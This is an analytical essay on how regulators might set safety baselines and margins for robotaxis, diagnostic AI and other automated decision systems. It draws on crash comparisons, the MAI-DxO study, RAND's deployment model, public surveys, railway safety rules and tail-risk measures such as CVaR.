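These are good reasons not to make authorisation depend on a collision target, but weaker reasons for having no target later. The Act already requires the transport secretary to assess the whole fleet's performance every year, but the draft gives no figure at which that performance would count as a failure.

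The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. In October, the technology trade association techUK supported the standard and the focus on behaviours but asked for more guidance on how to apply them. According to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, the department still had to analyse the responses, and Parliament must approve the final statement before it takes effect. Clinch and Chamberlayne, setting out a law firm's objections in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport And Centre For Connected And Autonomous*, argued that telling vehicles to "be considerate around" vulnerable road users sounded weaker than the careful and competent standard itself.

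### A crash outside a school

For several years, Waymo has tested its robotaxis against a modelled driver called NIEON, short for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. The model estimates when such a driver would react to a threat. Engineers can put this driver in the robotaxi's place in a simulation and see whether the driver would have crashed, and how hard.

NIEON is a stricter standard than an average driver because it models a driver who never looks at a phone and is more consistent than any real person. It also doesn't require crash statistics on careful drivers. But it mainly tests how a driver responds once a conflict has begun, and good drivers avoid many conflicts altogether, for instance by slowing down early.

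A crash on 23 January 2026 shows why the choice of comparison matters. A Waymo was passing an elementary school in Santa Monica as parents dropped off their children, with cars double-parked and a crossing guard on duty. A child ran into the road from behind a parked SUV. The car braked but hit the child, who walked away with minor injuries. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026) recounts that Waymo said the crash showed the safety benefit of its system, and that supporters argued a human would have hit the child at a higher speed. Koopman compared the car with a careful and competent driver, who would have expected a child to run out and slowed down beforehand.

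Both judgements can be correct. As an invented example, suppose a child appears 7 metres ahead and every car can slow by 8 metres per second for each second of braking.

| Driver | Speed when the child appears | Time before braking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | 8 m/s (about 18 mph) | 0.5 seconds | Hits the child at 4 m/s |
| Attentive person | 8 m/s | 1 second | Hits the child at 8 m/s |
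| Careful person who has slowed down | 5 m/s (about 11 mph) | 1 second | Stops just before the child |

The robotaxi does better than the attentive person because it reacts faster, but worse than the careful person because it was going too fast. A comparison that assumes every driver was going at the robotaxi's speed cannot show that this speed was too high.

Changing Lanes favours something like the standard for professional drivers but lists four problems with it. One is that after any crash, someone can say in hindsight that a reasonable driver would have gone more slowly, so the developer can never show that its car behaved well. This objection is weak in the Santa Monica case, where any experienced driver would have recognised the danger. A greater concern is that companies might avoid busy streets if every incident there led to liability. Critics also complain that investigators would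 demand a more detailed account of a machine's decisions than any person could give, though investigators would presumably want the same account from people if they could get it.

The last problem with a higher standard is that drunk and exhausted people continue to drive while companies work to meet it. That harm matters, but if it were the only consideration, it would justify any system that was safer than the average driver, no matter how it drove around children. A regulator can limit the delay by requiring extra caution first in places where the danger is obvious, such as school zones at drop-off time.

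### Waymo's reference driver

In June 2026, Waymo announced a successor to NIEON called ReD, or Reference Driver, which it developed with Delft University of Technology. Waymo (2026) describes ReD as a benchmark for a careful and competent driver. ReD estimates when a person would react and also selects whether to brake, swerve or do both. Waymo says ReD can also model how a driver anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict, which was needed in the school crash.

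*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) explains the model, which is based on active inference, a neuroscience theory that people act to minimize unpleasant surprises. The simulated driver judges the other car's position and speed from how large it looks and how quickly its image is growing. The driver then imagines many paths the other car might take, giving more weight to those that follow traffic rules until that car starts to break them. Surprise builds up as the driver's current plan looks worse. Once it reaches a threshold, the driver makes a new plan, weighing the danger of a crash against the drawbacks of braking hard, losing speed or leaving the lane.

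In one simulation, the car ahead began to brake at 0.8 seconds. The simulated driver noticed at 1.4 seconds and chose a new plan at 2.0 seconds. The driver's car began to slow at 2.2 seconds, because the driver needed time to move a foot between pedals. The response time, measured from when the car ahead began to brake to when the driver's car began to slow, was 1.4 seconds.

Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand to match how people behave when a car ahead brakes suddenly and when an oncoming car enters their lane. They then tested it, with the same settings, on a car turning into the driver's path at a junction. The model reproduced many features of human responses, although it steered at least half a second later than people did in one version of the oncoming-car test.

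The model matches human behaviour, including human failures. When the oncoming car headed straight for them, most people in a driving simulator crashed, and the model crashed in 82.3% of runs. When the model could evaluate ten times as many possible plans, it crashed in 51.6%. An automated car that crashed 65% of the time would crash less often than the standard model but more often than the version that plans more thoroughly. A model can describe people accurately without being careful and competent, so a regulator that uses such a model must decide how well the reference driver should plan.

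The published tests also involved only conflicts between two cars. They do not show how ReD would approach a school with children on the pavement, so they cannot settle the disagreement over Santa Monica. Waymo has released the research code under a non-commercial licence, so outside researchers can try the model on such cases. They should do so because four of the paper's seven authors work for Waymo, and a developer benefits from a comparator that is easy to beat.

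### Matching roads, vehicles and people

Even a comparison with the right kind of driver can fail if the system and the humans face different conditions. Koopman and Widen imagine a new automated car, with the latest safety equipment, driving through empty city streets in good weather. Its developer compares it with average drivers, whose cars are typically 12 years old and who also drive on dangerous rural roads, in snow and sometimes after drinking.

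A like-for-like comparison adjusts for the driving environment, the vehicle, the drivers and the people at risk. It asks how often humans would cause harm if they did the same mix of work as the system:

matched baseline = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

The human baseline should weight the human rate of harm in each set of conditions by the share of the system's work done there. Suppose people cause one serious crash per million miles on motorways and four on city streets. If they drive equally far on each, their overall rate is 2.5. For a robotaxi company that does 90% of its driving on motorways and the rest on city streets, the baseline should be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4, or 1.3. If its cars cause 1.5 serious crashes per million miles, they look 40% safer against the overall human rate, but they are about 15% more dangerous than people driving the same mix of roads.

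The same correction matters when a system renews simple prescriptions and doctors keep the complicated ones. The system could make fewer errors overall than the doctors even if it were worse at every kind of prescription. A benefits agency has the same problem if its software handles straightforward claims and officials handle disputes.

Some differences between human drivers and driving software call for a policy decision. A developer should get no credit for choosing easy roads, but never being drunk is an advantage of the software itself. Excluding drunk drivers from the baseline sets a higher standard for the software, while including them gives a better estimate of how many crashes it will prevent if it replaces drivers of every kind. A regulator can publish both figures, as long as it labels which baseline each one uses.

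Matching also has limits. If researchers divide crashes by road, weather, time of day, vehicle and type of victim, many groups will contain no crashes. Koopman and Widen note that small mismatches would not matter if the system were at least ten times safer, but a smaller improvement could be enough to show that people are better off.

### Better brakes and a worse driver

The most misleading comparison may be one in which the system and the human drivers have different equipment. Suppose that, over the same distance, ordinary cars with human drivers have 100 injury crashes, new cars with automatic emergency braking and human drivers have 75, and the same new cars driven by software have 90. The developer can report 10% fewer crashes than the ordinary fleet, but the improvement comes from the brakes. In the new cars, replacing the human driver with software raises crashes by 20%, from 75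 to 90.

Koopman and Widen use the term "risk subsidy" for cases where the safety gained from one technology offsets the harm added by another. They cite Goodall's 2023 analysis of a feature that drives under human supervision. After adjustment, early adopters had an estimated 11% more crashes with the feature on than off, even though their cars were reportedly much safer than the American fleet. Comparing a system with the whole fleet can therefore hide the harm it adds. Because a person supervised the feature, the result does not show that driverless cars have the same problem.

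The right baseline depends on what else people could have. If a regulator can require automatic braking in every new car, the robotaxis' 90 crashes should be compared with the 75 that human drivers would have with the same brakes, and the software makes things worse. If only robotaxis would ever have the brakes, 90 crashes are still better than the 100 that human drivers have without them.

Public agencies can make the same mistake. Suppose an agency corrects its records just before it introduces the benefits system, and errors fall from 100 to 60 per 1,000. If officials using the corrected records would have made only 50 errors, the agency should have kept the officials. It could check this by giving the officials and the system the same records.

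### Which doctors?

On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. The system starts with a patient's initial complaint, decides what to ask and which tests to order, and revises its ideas as answers arrive. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives these results:

| Cases | Correct diagnoses by MAI-DxO | Correct diagnoses by generalist physicians |
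|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 emergency cases | 80.3% | 46.8% |

The physicians were general practitioners and internists who worked alone, with access to reference materials. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that specialists or medical teams usually handle cases as hard as those in the journal, and that the study did not compare the system with them. A hospital that already has such a team cannot tell from these figures whether the system would do better. The comparison is much closer to the real choice for a clinic with one generalist and no one to consult.

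An earlier test shows how much the working conditions matter. According to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, 21 American and British generalists got 19.9% of the journal's cases right when they could not use search engines, textbooks or colleagues. The system got about 85% right. In the later test, the doctors' score nearly doubled while the system's hardly changed, so the system went from scoring about four times as high as the doctors to a little over twice as high. Access to references probably explains part of the doctors' improvement, although the two groups may have differed in other ways.

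The comparison also depends on how the researchers built the test. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which software answered requests for information from the doctor or the system, and could invent plausible results for medical tests that the original case did not describe. A doctor used to examining patients has to work from written answers, some of them invented.

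 A doctor used to examining people has to work from written answers, some of which no patient ever gave.

The emergency cases are closer to ordinary practice, but they were also selected. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that they came from patients who were admitted to a hospital after an emergency visit and had an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis. They exclude people who went straight to intensive care. Clinicians who reviewed 71 of the cases corrected 13 of the reference diagnoses, so some of those in the unreviewed cases may be wrong too. The system's lead of more than 30 percentage points is still strong evidence that it diagnoses written cases better than generalists working alone. The study did not test whether patients would be treated safely or recover.

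The system can also be compared with simpler software. UA.News reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, given only a short prompt, correctly diagnosed 78.9% of the hard cases. Most of the advantage over the doctors therefore came from the underlying model, so a hospital deciding whether to buy the full system should also compare it with that model.

Comparing a system with the best available expert makes sense when patients would otherwise see that expert, because it protects them from losing good care to a cheaper replacement. The same comparison can harm other patients, since a system that is worse than the country's leading specialist may be far better than the doctors available to them.

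### When the alternative is no service

For people who cannot see a doctor, even a mediocre system may be an improvement. But having no doctor is a very easy comparator to beat. Even the worst model in the NOHARM study did better than recommending nothing.

It is also often wrong to describe the alternative to a system as "no service". The patient in Gringras's scenario who was running out of alprazolam had a psychiatrist's appointment in six weeks. A fair comparison would include both the danger of waiting and the care she would eventually get. The alternative can also change after a system arrives. If a health service stops recruiting doctors because it has the software, the software may be the only reason patients have no other service.

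For transport, the same comparator can be impossible to beat. A blind man who stays at home has no risk of dying in a robotaxi, so any journey looks harmful if the regulator counts only crashes. The regulator must also count what he loses by staying at home.

### Doctors working with AI

Many institutions would rather give doctors AI than replace them with it. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay published in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026, argues that a doctor using AI will often provide worse care than AI alone. Its authors include Ezekiel Emanuel, an oncologist and former White House adviser, and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla.

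They argue that generative AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks: gathering relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment in line with guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen as AI improves and doctors who rely on it lose their skills. They also say that, in medicine and other fields, once AI alone consistently outperforms people alone, it also outperforms people working with AI. If so, requiring a doctor to correct the AI would probably make care worse. Owens (2026) reports in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that they predict autonomous AI will be ready for some medical work by 2030.

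There is some evidence for this. Advisory Board (2026) describes a 2024 study in which adding doctors to AI-driven case studies produced significantly worse results than AI alone. It may seem odd that a second opinion could do harm, but the arithmetic is simple. Let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that the doctor corrects, and o the share of its right answers that she wrongly overrides. Her involvement reduces errors only if

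c × e > o × (1 − e)

Suppose a clinician reviewing an AI's decisions corrects 30% of its errors. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, she reduces total errors as long as she overrides fewer than about 3.3% of its right answers. If it is wrong in only 2%, the limit falls to about 0.6%. The better the AI becomes, the more accurate she has to be about when to disagree. The severity of errors also matters. If the mistakes she catches would have killed patients and the ones she introduces lead to unnecessary blood tests, her involvement is worth having even if total errors rise.

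The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, replied with a framework that keeps them central to patient care. It gives them lasting responsibility for human connection, clinical judgement and the responsible use of technology. Owens reports that the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, said doctors have to be in the loop and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. He also questioned whether performing a diagnostic test is the practice of medicine.

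Whyte is right that medicine involves more than the five tasks, but this doesn't answer the essay, whose claim concerns only those tasks. A patient may want a doctor to explain a diagnosis and comfort her without needing the doctor to approve the diagnosis. To defend mandatory approval, the AMA would have to show that doctors catch enough serious errors to outweigh the ones they introduce.

A reader makes a better objection in a comment on a post by Prasad, a doctor who finds the essay's main claim plausible. The reader argues that most studies in which AI beats doctors use cases that an expert has already checked and organized. Real medical records contain mistakes, and patients leave things out. Because a doctor has nothing to correct in a tidy case, a study may miss the most useful thing she does, which is to find out what is true. Microsoft's system had to request its information, which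 answers part of this objection, but the replies came from software working from a prepared case.

People and AI can also miss different things, which is why combined plans did best in the NOHARM study. But those plans included every suggestion the model made, and doctors in a clinic might reject the best ones. So how a doctor and an AI share the work may matter as much as whether a doctor is present.

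Having a doctor approve each decision can also give false reassurance. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be harmless while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the warning may lead to an unnecessary biopsy, but if she overrides it, she has to justify herself and may be liable if the tool is right. The paper concludes that this arrangement moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors who have too little time to exercise it. It agrees with the *JAMA* essay that a doctor is an unreliable safeguard, but someone could accept this and still want a doctor to make the decision.

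Both sides of the dispute have interests at stake. eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* notes that the chief executive of a health technology company co-wrote the essay, while the AMA speaks for people whose work AI might replace. Better evidence would come from randomly assigning similar patients to AI alone, a doctor alone or a doctor with AI, and recording what happened to them. In Microsoft's planned study at a Boston hospital, patients will instead use the system alongside their standard treatment, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions.

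## Setting how much better the system must be

The margin is how much better than the baseline a system must be. Some people state it as a percentage and others as a multiple. A system that causes 10% less harm than people is about 1.1 times as safe, one that causes 75% less is four times as safe, and one that causes 90% less is ten times as safe. In the example of the million decisions, the system causes 50 serious harms and people cause 100, so the system is twice as safe.

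Multiples can make a large margin sound more valuable than it is. If people cause 100 harms, a system twice as safe prevents 50 of them. Making it ten times as safe prevents another 40, and making it a hundred times as safe prevents only nine more.

### The cost of waiting

The best-known argument for a small margin is in *The Enemy of Good*, by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American policy research organisation. They compare allowing automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

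The comparison needs many assumptions, which *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) leaves to the user. They include how much people would drive without automated cars, how much safer ordinary cars become, how quickly automated cars spread, whether they make people travel more, how safe they are at first and later, and whether upgrades reach cars already on the road. The model only calculates how many people would die each year if the assumptions were true, so Kalra and Groves ran it on 500 different futures.

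In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), waiting for safer self-driving cars never saved more lives over the long term, and in some futures it led to more than half a million additional deaths. In one future, cars 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of American miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, nearly perfect cars go on sale in 2040 and reach 80% of miles in 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

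Some of that gap exists because people replace their cars slowly, so a late start delays the benefits for decades. A benefits agency, by contrast, could move every claim to new software in a weekend, so waiting would cause harm only during the wait itself.

The result also depends on how much a system improves through use. Kalra and Groves assumed that automated cars improve mainly by driving, so a large fleet improves faster than a few test cars. Waiting could work out nearly as well as deploying early only if the cars improved quickly without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves considered implausible.

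A simplified version with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose people would cause 100 serious harms a year for the next 20 years, and a new system would at first cause 90 a year. Once in use, the system makes every decision, and the number of harms it causes each year falls by 10 annually until it reaches 10. While the system is in testing, the number it would cause falls by either 5 or 10 annually.

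| When the system goes into use | Harms over 20 years if testing improves it by 5 a year | Harms over 20 years if testing improves it by 10 a year |
|---|---|---|
| At once, when 10% better than people | 560 | 560 |
| When twice as safe | 1,020 | 660 |
| When four times as safe | 1,390 | 840 |
| When ten times as safe | 1,640 | 920 |

Waiting for a fourfold improvement leads to 830 additional harms if testing is slow, but only 280 if the system learns as much from testing as from use. Waiting never reduces total harm in this example, because the system is better than people from the first day.

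Since 2017, robotaxis have improved a great deal without widespread use. Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026) cites Waymo's figures, which show 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human benchmarks over more than 220 million driverless miles. Americans drive over 3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo achieved this in less than a ten-thousandth of that distance. But Waymo improved while carrying passengers on public streets, so its record supports starting early on a small scale more than waiting.

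Kalra and Groves did not conclude that 10% was the right margin. In a passage that Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) quotes, they wrote that a standard just above the human average might be too permissive, given what society expects of machines, and that a middle ground might save the most lives. Kalra feared that a crash involving even a relatively safe car could cause a backlash that stopped the whole industry. (RAND disclosed that her spouse had co-founded a company developing automated vehicles, and said that this had not influenced the research.)

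Suppose a scandal takes the early system in the simplified example out of use after two years, and it returns 15 years later without improvement. Total harm rises from 560 to 1,850. If testing is slow, immediate use still has lower expected harm than waiting for a fourfold improvement unless the chance of such a scandal is above about 64%. If testing is fast, the threshold is only about 22%. Both figures assume that the safer system would cause no scandal, which favors waiting.

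### Why 10% may be too little

Even a regulator who cares only about total harm may need a margin above 10%. If robotaxis are 10% safer per mile but low fares lead people to travel 20% further, total harm rises by 8%. The cars would have to be about 17% safer per mile to keep total harm unchanged. Koopman expects cheap automated travel to increase driving, so he prefers to count deaths per person in the population rather than deaths per mile.

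A system only slightly safer than the average person can also leave careful people worse off. In the earlier example of 100 drivers, the average was 0.95 crashes but the careful majority averaged 0.5, so a self-driving car would have to crash 47% less often than average to match that majority.

Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, estimated from recordings of more than 3,500 American drivers that sober, rested, attentive and cautious driving led to 33% fewer crashes than driving in general, counting even minor bumps. A regulator who requires a system to match that kind of driving is therefore requiring it to be about 1.5 times as safe as average, measured by crash rate, even if the rule contains no number. Britain refused to set a numerical target, but its "careful and competent driver" standard has a similar effect.

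### What the public asks for

In surveys, the public wants a much larger margin. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) surveyed 499 people in Tianjin, China. Each person considered either human-driven or self-driving cars and rated a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, from "never accept" to "fully accept". The researchers then compared the risks that equal shares of people would accept from each kind of car. To be tolerable, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Half the respondents wanted a risk about a hundred times lower than the current one.

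Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 South Koreans and got a similar ratio for deaths, 5.5. The ratio was 4.0 for injuries and 3.5 for property damage.

These multiples compare the risk people would accept from self-driving cars with the risk they would accept from human drivers, not with the actual risk of human driving, which is much higher. Half of the Koreans would accept a yearly risk of death of 1 in 100,000 from human driving, but the actual risk was 8.5 in 100,000, so a regulator who took the answers literally would have to ban human drivers. For self-driving cars, half would accept about 1 in 450,000, which is 38 times safer than the country's roads.

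Goodall also found that the Chinese survey's introduction gave American rates of crashes, injuries and deaths that were about a quarter of the real ones. This may have led respondents to ask for lower risks than they would have otherwise.

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked 1,745 Americans for the minimum safety at which they would accept a ride. Half answered about a self-driving car and half about a human driver with a known safety record. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. The median respondent thought 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. People with a higher opinion of their own driving demanded safer cars. In a second survey, of 896 people, most placed themselves among the safest quarter of drivers.

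In *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, Nees (2019) found the same overconfidence. Of 504 drivers, 81% rated themselves safer than the median driver, and most would allow self-driving cars on public roads only if the cars were safer than they believed themselves to be. Most set the required level of safety between the 95th and 99th percentile of drivers. Goodall pointed out that this standard may be impossible to meet because many people never crash in their lives, and so a car at the 99th percentile might not be allowed to crash at all.

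If overconfidence caused these demands, correcting it should reduce them. Shariff and colleagues tested this on 1,925 people, half of whom first learned that most people overrate themselves. That half lowered their ratings of their own driving from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st. They also demanded less of human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars did not detectably change. Across the experiment, people on average wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%.

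Recent polls measure people's comfort and preferences instead of the safety margin they would require. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 71% of Americans would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car. In an April 2026 poll by Opinium, 71% of British adults preferred a taxi with a human driver and 8% preferred a driverless one. YouGov (2025) found that Americans also preferred a human driver even if cost and convenience were equal, and 53% said they would not be comfortable in a driverless taxi under any circumstances. A larger safety margin may persuade few people who feel that way.

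Trust may matter more than fear. Liu, Wang and Vincent asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a ride in either a human-driven taxi or a self-driving one, each with average safety. The students accepted less risk from the self-driving taxi, and the difference came from lower trust in it, not from greater fear.

### Whether public demands should bind a regulator

The public has a reasonable claim to be heard, because many of the people at risk never choose the system. Someone who dislikes robotaxis can refuse to ride in one but still has to cross streets where they drive. A benefits claimant can't take her case to a different agency. When individuals cannot consent, a regulator needs some other way to take their views into account.

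However, most of these surveys asked about accepting a ride, which people could still refuse. A regulator that used the answers to keep robotaxis off the road would also be deciding for the minority who want them. Pedestrians and cyclists, who can't opt out of other people's driving, may want them more than most. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a 2018 study in which both groups viewed automated vehicles more favourably than regular drivers did. It also notes that researchers usually ask how risky people find automated vehicles and seldom ask how risky they find the human drivers around them.

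The surveys are therefore better evidence of how people might react to early crashes than of what margin the law should require. Those reactions matter because a backlash can do more harm than a delay. But a regulator could respond to distrust by publishing crash data or allowing independent investigations, without keeping a safer system out of use. The multiples come only from questions about vehicles, so there is also little reason to apply them to prescriptions or benefits.

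### The Gain and Guard Rule

In June 2026, Families for Safe Streets proposed a tenfold margin. People whose relatives had been killed or seriously injured in crashes founded the American organisation in 2014. Its rule, set out in Families for Safe Streets' *Safety First, Always*, has two conditions that automated vehicles must meet before full commercial deployment:

- Gain: rates of death, injury and crashes must be at least ten times lower than for human driving, on average across all authorised operating domains, weighted by how much the vehicles drive in each.
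- Guard: none of these rates may be higher than for human driving in any single authorised domain.

The second condition rules out systems that are safer on average but more dangerous in a particular domain. Suppose people cause 95 harms in routine cases and 5 in disputed ones, while a system causes 2 and 8. The system causes a tenth as many harms overall, but it fails the second condition because it causes more harms in disputed cases.

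A vehicle would pass through five stages, from simulation to full deployment, and regulators would decide when it could advance. Changing Lanes, whose author contributed to the framework and endorses it, explains that vehicles could operate in supervised pilots before they were ten times safer. The framework gives two and four times safer as example thresholds for the pilot stages.

Marco Conner, the organisation's policy counsel, defends the rule in Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*. He argues that comparing automated vehicles with human drivers is like judging a new seat belt by whether it works as well as no seat belt. He prefers commercial aviation as a model, which is up to 1,000 times safer than driving per passenger-mile. He thinks a tenfold margin is achievable because Waymo claims to be roughly 8 to 12 times safer than human drivers, and he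 wants the required margin to rise eventually towards a hundredfold.

Changing Lanes goes further and says Waymo has already reached the tenfold standard, if its figures are right. This is true of serious-injury crashes, where a 94% reduction makes Waymo about 17 times as safe. But the rule also covers other injury crashes, and Waymo's 82% reduction in all injury crashes makes it less than six times as safe. Proving a tenfold margin for deaths would take far more driving.

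A system that is ten times safer causes 90% less harm, so the rule sets the same threshold as the strictest policy in RAND's comparison, and RAND's objection applies to it. The reply is that pilots let companies keep learning. In the simplified example, suppose testing is slow, but small pilots begin once the system is twice as safe and improve it as quickly as full use would. The system becomes ten times safer in year 13 instead of year 17, and total harm falls from 1,640 to 1,280. Deploying the system fully once it is twice as safe would reduce total harm to 1,020. The pilots prevent some of the harm that waiting causes, but while they run, people still make nearly all the decisions and cause 100 harms a year.

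The rule could also protect Waymo from competition if no other company can meet it. Changing Lanes answers that competitors can use the pilots to catch up. Whether they can depends on how large regulators allow the pilots to be, since a company with twenty cars cannot earn much money or gather much data.

One reader commenting on Changing Lanes called tenfold an arbitrary round number and observed that nobody would stop a city from building a roundabout because it made a junction only 25% safer. The comparison is good, although engineers can predict the effects of a roundabout better than those of new driving software. Requiring some margin is a sensible protection against being wrong about the software, but there is less need for it as evidence accumulates.

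The rule makes it harder for a system to qualify in places with safer roads. Suppose human drivers cause 100 serious crashes in one city and 20 in another, over the same distance. A robotaxi that would cause 5 in either city could operate in the first, where the limit is 10, but not in the second, where the limit is 2, even though it would prevent three quarters of the serious crashes there.

The main reply to these readers was political. Many people want to stop robotaxis however safe they are, and a demanding standard may win over the undecided and prevent a setback like the one that ended Cruise's robotaxi business. A reader answered that determined opponents would ask for more. Both could be right, but if the margin is meant to gain public support, a regulator should say so and be willing to lower it once support is secure.

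### Three rules from industry and the railways

The European railway standard EN 50126 describes three other ways to decide how safe a new system must be, none of which requires a fixed multiple.

British safety law requires many risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable". Whoever creates a risk must keep reducing it until the cost of the next reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An English court gave the phrase this meaning in 1949, in a case about a miner killed at work. British guidance also generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

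Suppose preventing one harm is worth £100,000, and the developer of the system that causes 50 harms a year could make three changes, each of which would prevent ten. The first change costs £20,000 per harm prevented, so the developer must make it. The second costs £200,000 per harm. It would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but a cost of twice the benefit is probably not grossly disproportionate, so the developer must make that change too. The third costs £2 million per harm, and the developer can refuse it. With the first two changes made, the system causes 30 harms a year and passes.

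Under this rule, the developer must make cheap improvements however good the system already is. Someone must also put a price on harm, and the developer usually knows more than the regulator about what each change would cost.

The French railway rule requires a new transport system to be *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "at least as good overall", as an equivalent existing system. The system with 50 harms passes if the existing system is people who cause 100. If another agency already runs software that causes 40, that software could become the reference, and the system would fail. The standard therefore becomes stricter as technology improves, without anyone setting a new threshold. The rule's weakness is that "overall" allows a new system to shift risk from some people to others, as long as total harm does not rise.

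Minimum endogenous mortality, a rule from Germany, limits the risk to each person without comparing the system with the process it replaces. It starts from the age group with the lowest death rate, children aged 5 to 15, and takes their yearly risk of death from technological causes as 2 in 10,000. A new system may add no more than a twentieth of that risk, or 1 death a year per 100,000 people, because a person may be exposed to about twenty such systems. The limit for serious injuries is ten times higher.

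If the million decisions affect a million people once each, 50 harms a year is 5 per 100,000 people. The system passes if the harms are serious injuries, but if they are deaths, the rate is five times the limit. If the same decisions affect only 100,000 people, ten times each, the system fails whether the harms are injuries or deaths. The rule helps identify when a few people carry most of the risk. But applying it could mean rejecting a system that halves the number of deaths and keeping the more dangerous human process. It also can't be applied to lost wages or benefits, which have no equivalent of the natural death rate to compare with.

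The rules give very different answers for the same system:

| Rule | Harms allowed per million decisions | Does the system with 50 harms pass? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% better than people | 90 | Yes |
| Four to five times as safe as people | 20 to 25 | No |
| Gain and Guard Rule | 10, with no increase in any operating domain | No, though it might qualify for a pilot |
| As low as reasonably practicable | 30, given the costs above | Not until the developer makes two changes |
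| At least as good overall | 100, or 40 if better software is already in use | Yes, or no if better software exists |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | 100 serious injuries or 10 deaths, if each decision affects a different person | Yes for injuries, no for deaths |

A regulator can use more than one of them. It could admit the system with 50 harms, because that system is clearly better than people even after allowing for increased use, and give the developer a deadline for the two affordable changes. If those changes took two years, admitting the system first would prevent about 100 serious harms in the meantime, but if they took a week, waiting would make more sense.

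## Limiting rare, severe and simultaneous failures

Two systems can average the same number of serious harms a year but differ in how likely they are to cause many at once. Suppose system A makes a million decisions a year and causes about 50 unrelated serious harms, such as a missed allergy in one town and a misread road sign in another. System B usually causes 30, but each year there is a 1% chance that its developer releases a faulty update that causes 2,000 more before anyone stops it. B's average is also 50 (30 + 0.01 × 2,000).

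A regulator who looked only at expected harm would have no reason to prefer either system, since both cause an average of 50 harms a year, compared with 100 for the people they replaced. A regulator who watched them for a few years would probably prefer B, because in 99 years out of 100 it causes about 40% fewer harms than A. But in the remaining year, B causes about 20 times as many harms as the people it replaced. The risk of such rare but very severe outcomes is called tail risk.

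### Measuring the worst years

Banks and insurers face the same problem with investments that usually do well but occasionally ruin their owners. They commonly measure this risk in two ways, both of which work for harm as well as financial loss.

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a system will not exceed with a chosen probability. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, define it in this way, where L is the loss in a year and β (beta) is the chosen probability, often 95% or 99%:

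VaR_β = the smallest number a for which P(L ≤ a) ≥ β

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the years at or beyond that level:

CVaR_β = 1/(1 − β) × ∫ L p(L) dL, over all losses L ≥ VaR_β

Here p(L) is the probability density of a loss L. Years with losses of at least VaR make up a share 1 − β of all years, so dividing by 1 − β gives their average loss. If β is 99%, CVaR is the mean loss in the worst 1% of years. CVaR is never lower than VaR.

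For systems A and B, assuming that the ordinary harms occur independently, the measures come out as follows:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average harms a year | 50 | 50 |
| 95% VaR | 62 | 40 |
| 95% CVaR | about 65 | about 440 |
| 99% CVaR | about 70 | about 2,030 |

The 95% VaR makes B look much safer, because years with a faulty update are too rare to affect it. The VaR would still be 40 if the update caused two million harms. *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) points out that the largest losses can grow a great deal without changing VaR.

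Rockafellar and Uryasev also found a simpler way to calculate CVaR:

CVaR_β = the lowest value, over all a, of a + (average of max(0, L − a)) / (1 − β)

For B at 95%, the formula is lowest when a is 40. Harms above 40 average about 20 a year across all years, nearly all of them from the 1% chance of about 1,990 extra harms. Dividing 20 by 0.05 gives 400, and adding 40 gives 440. The formula lets a developer comparing many designs search for the one with the lowest CVaR without first working out the VaR of each.

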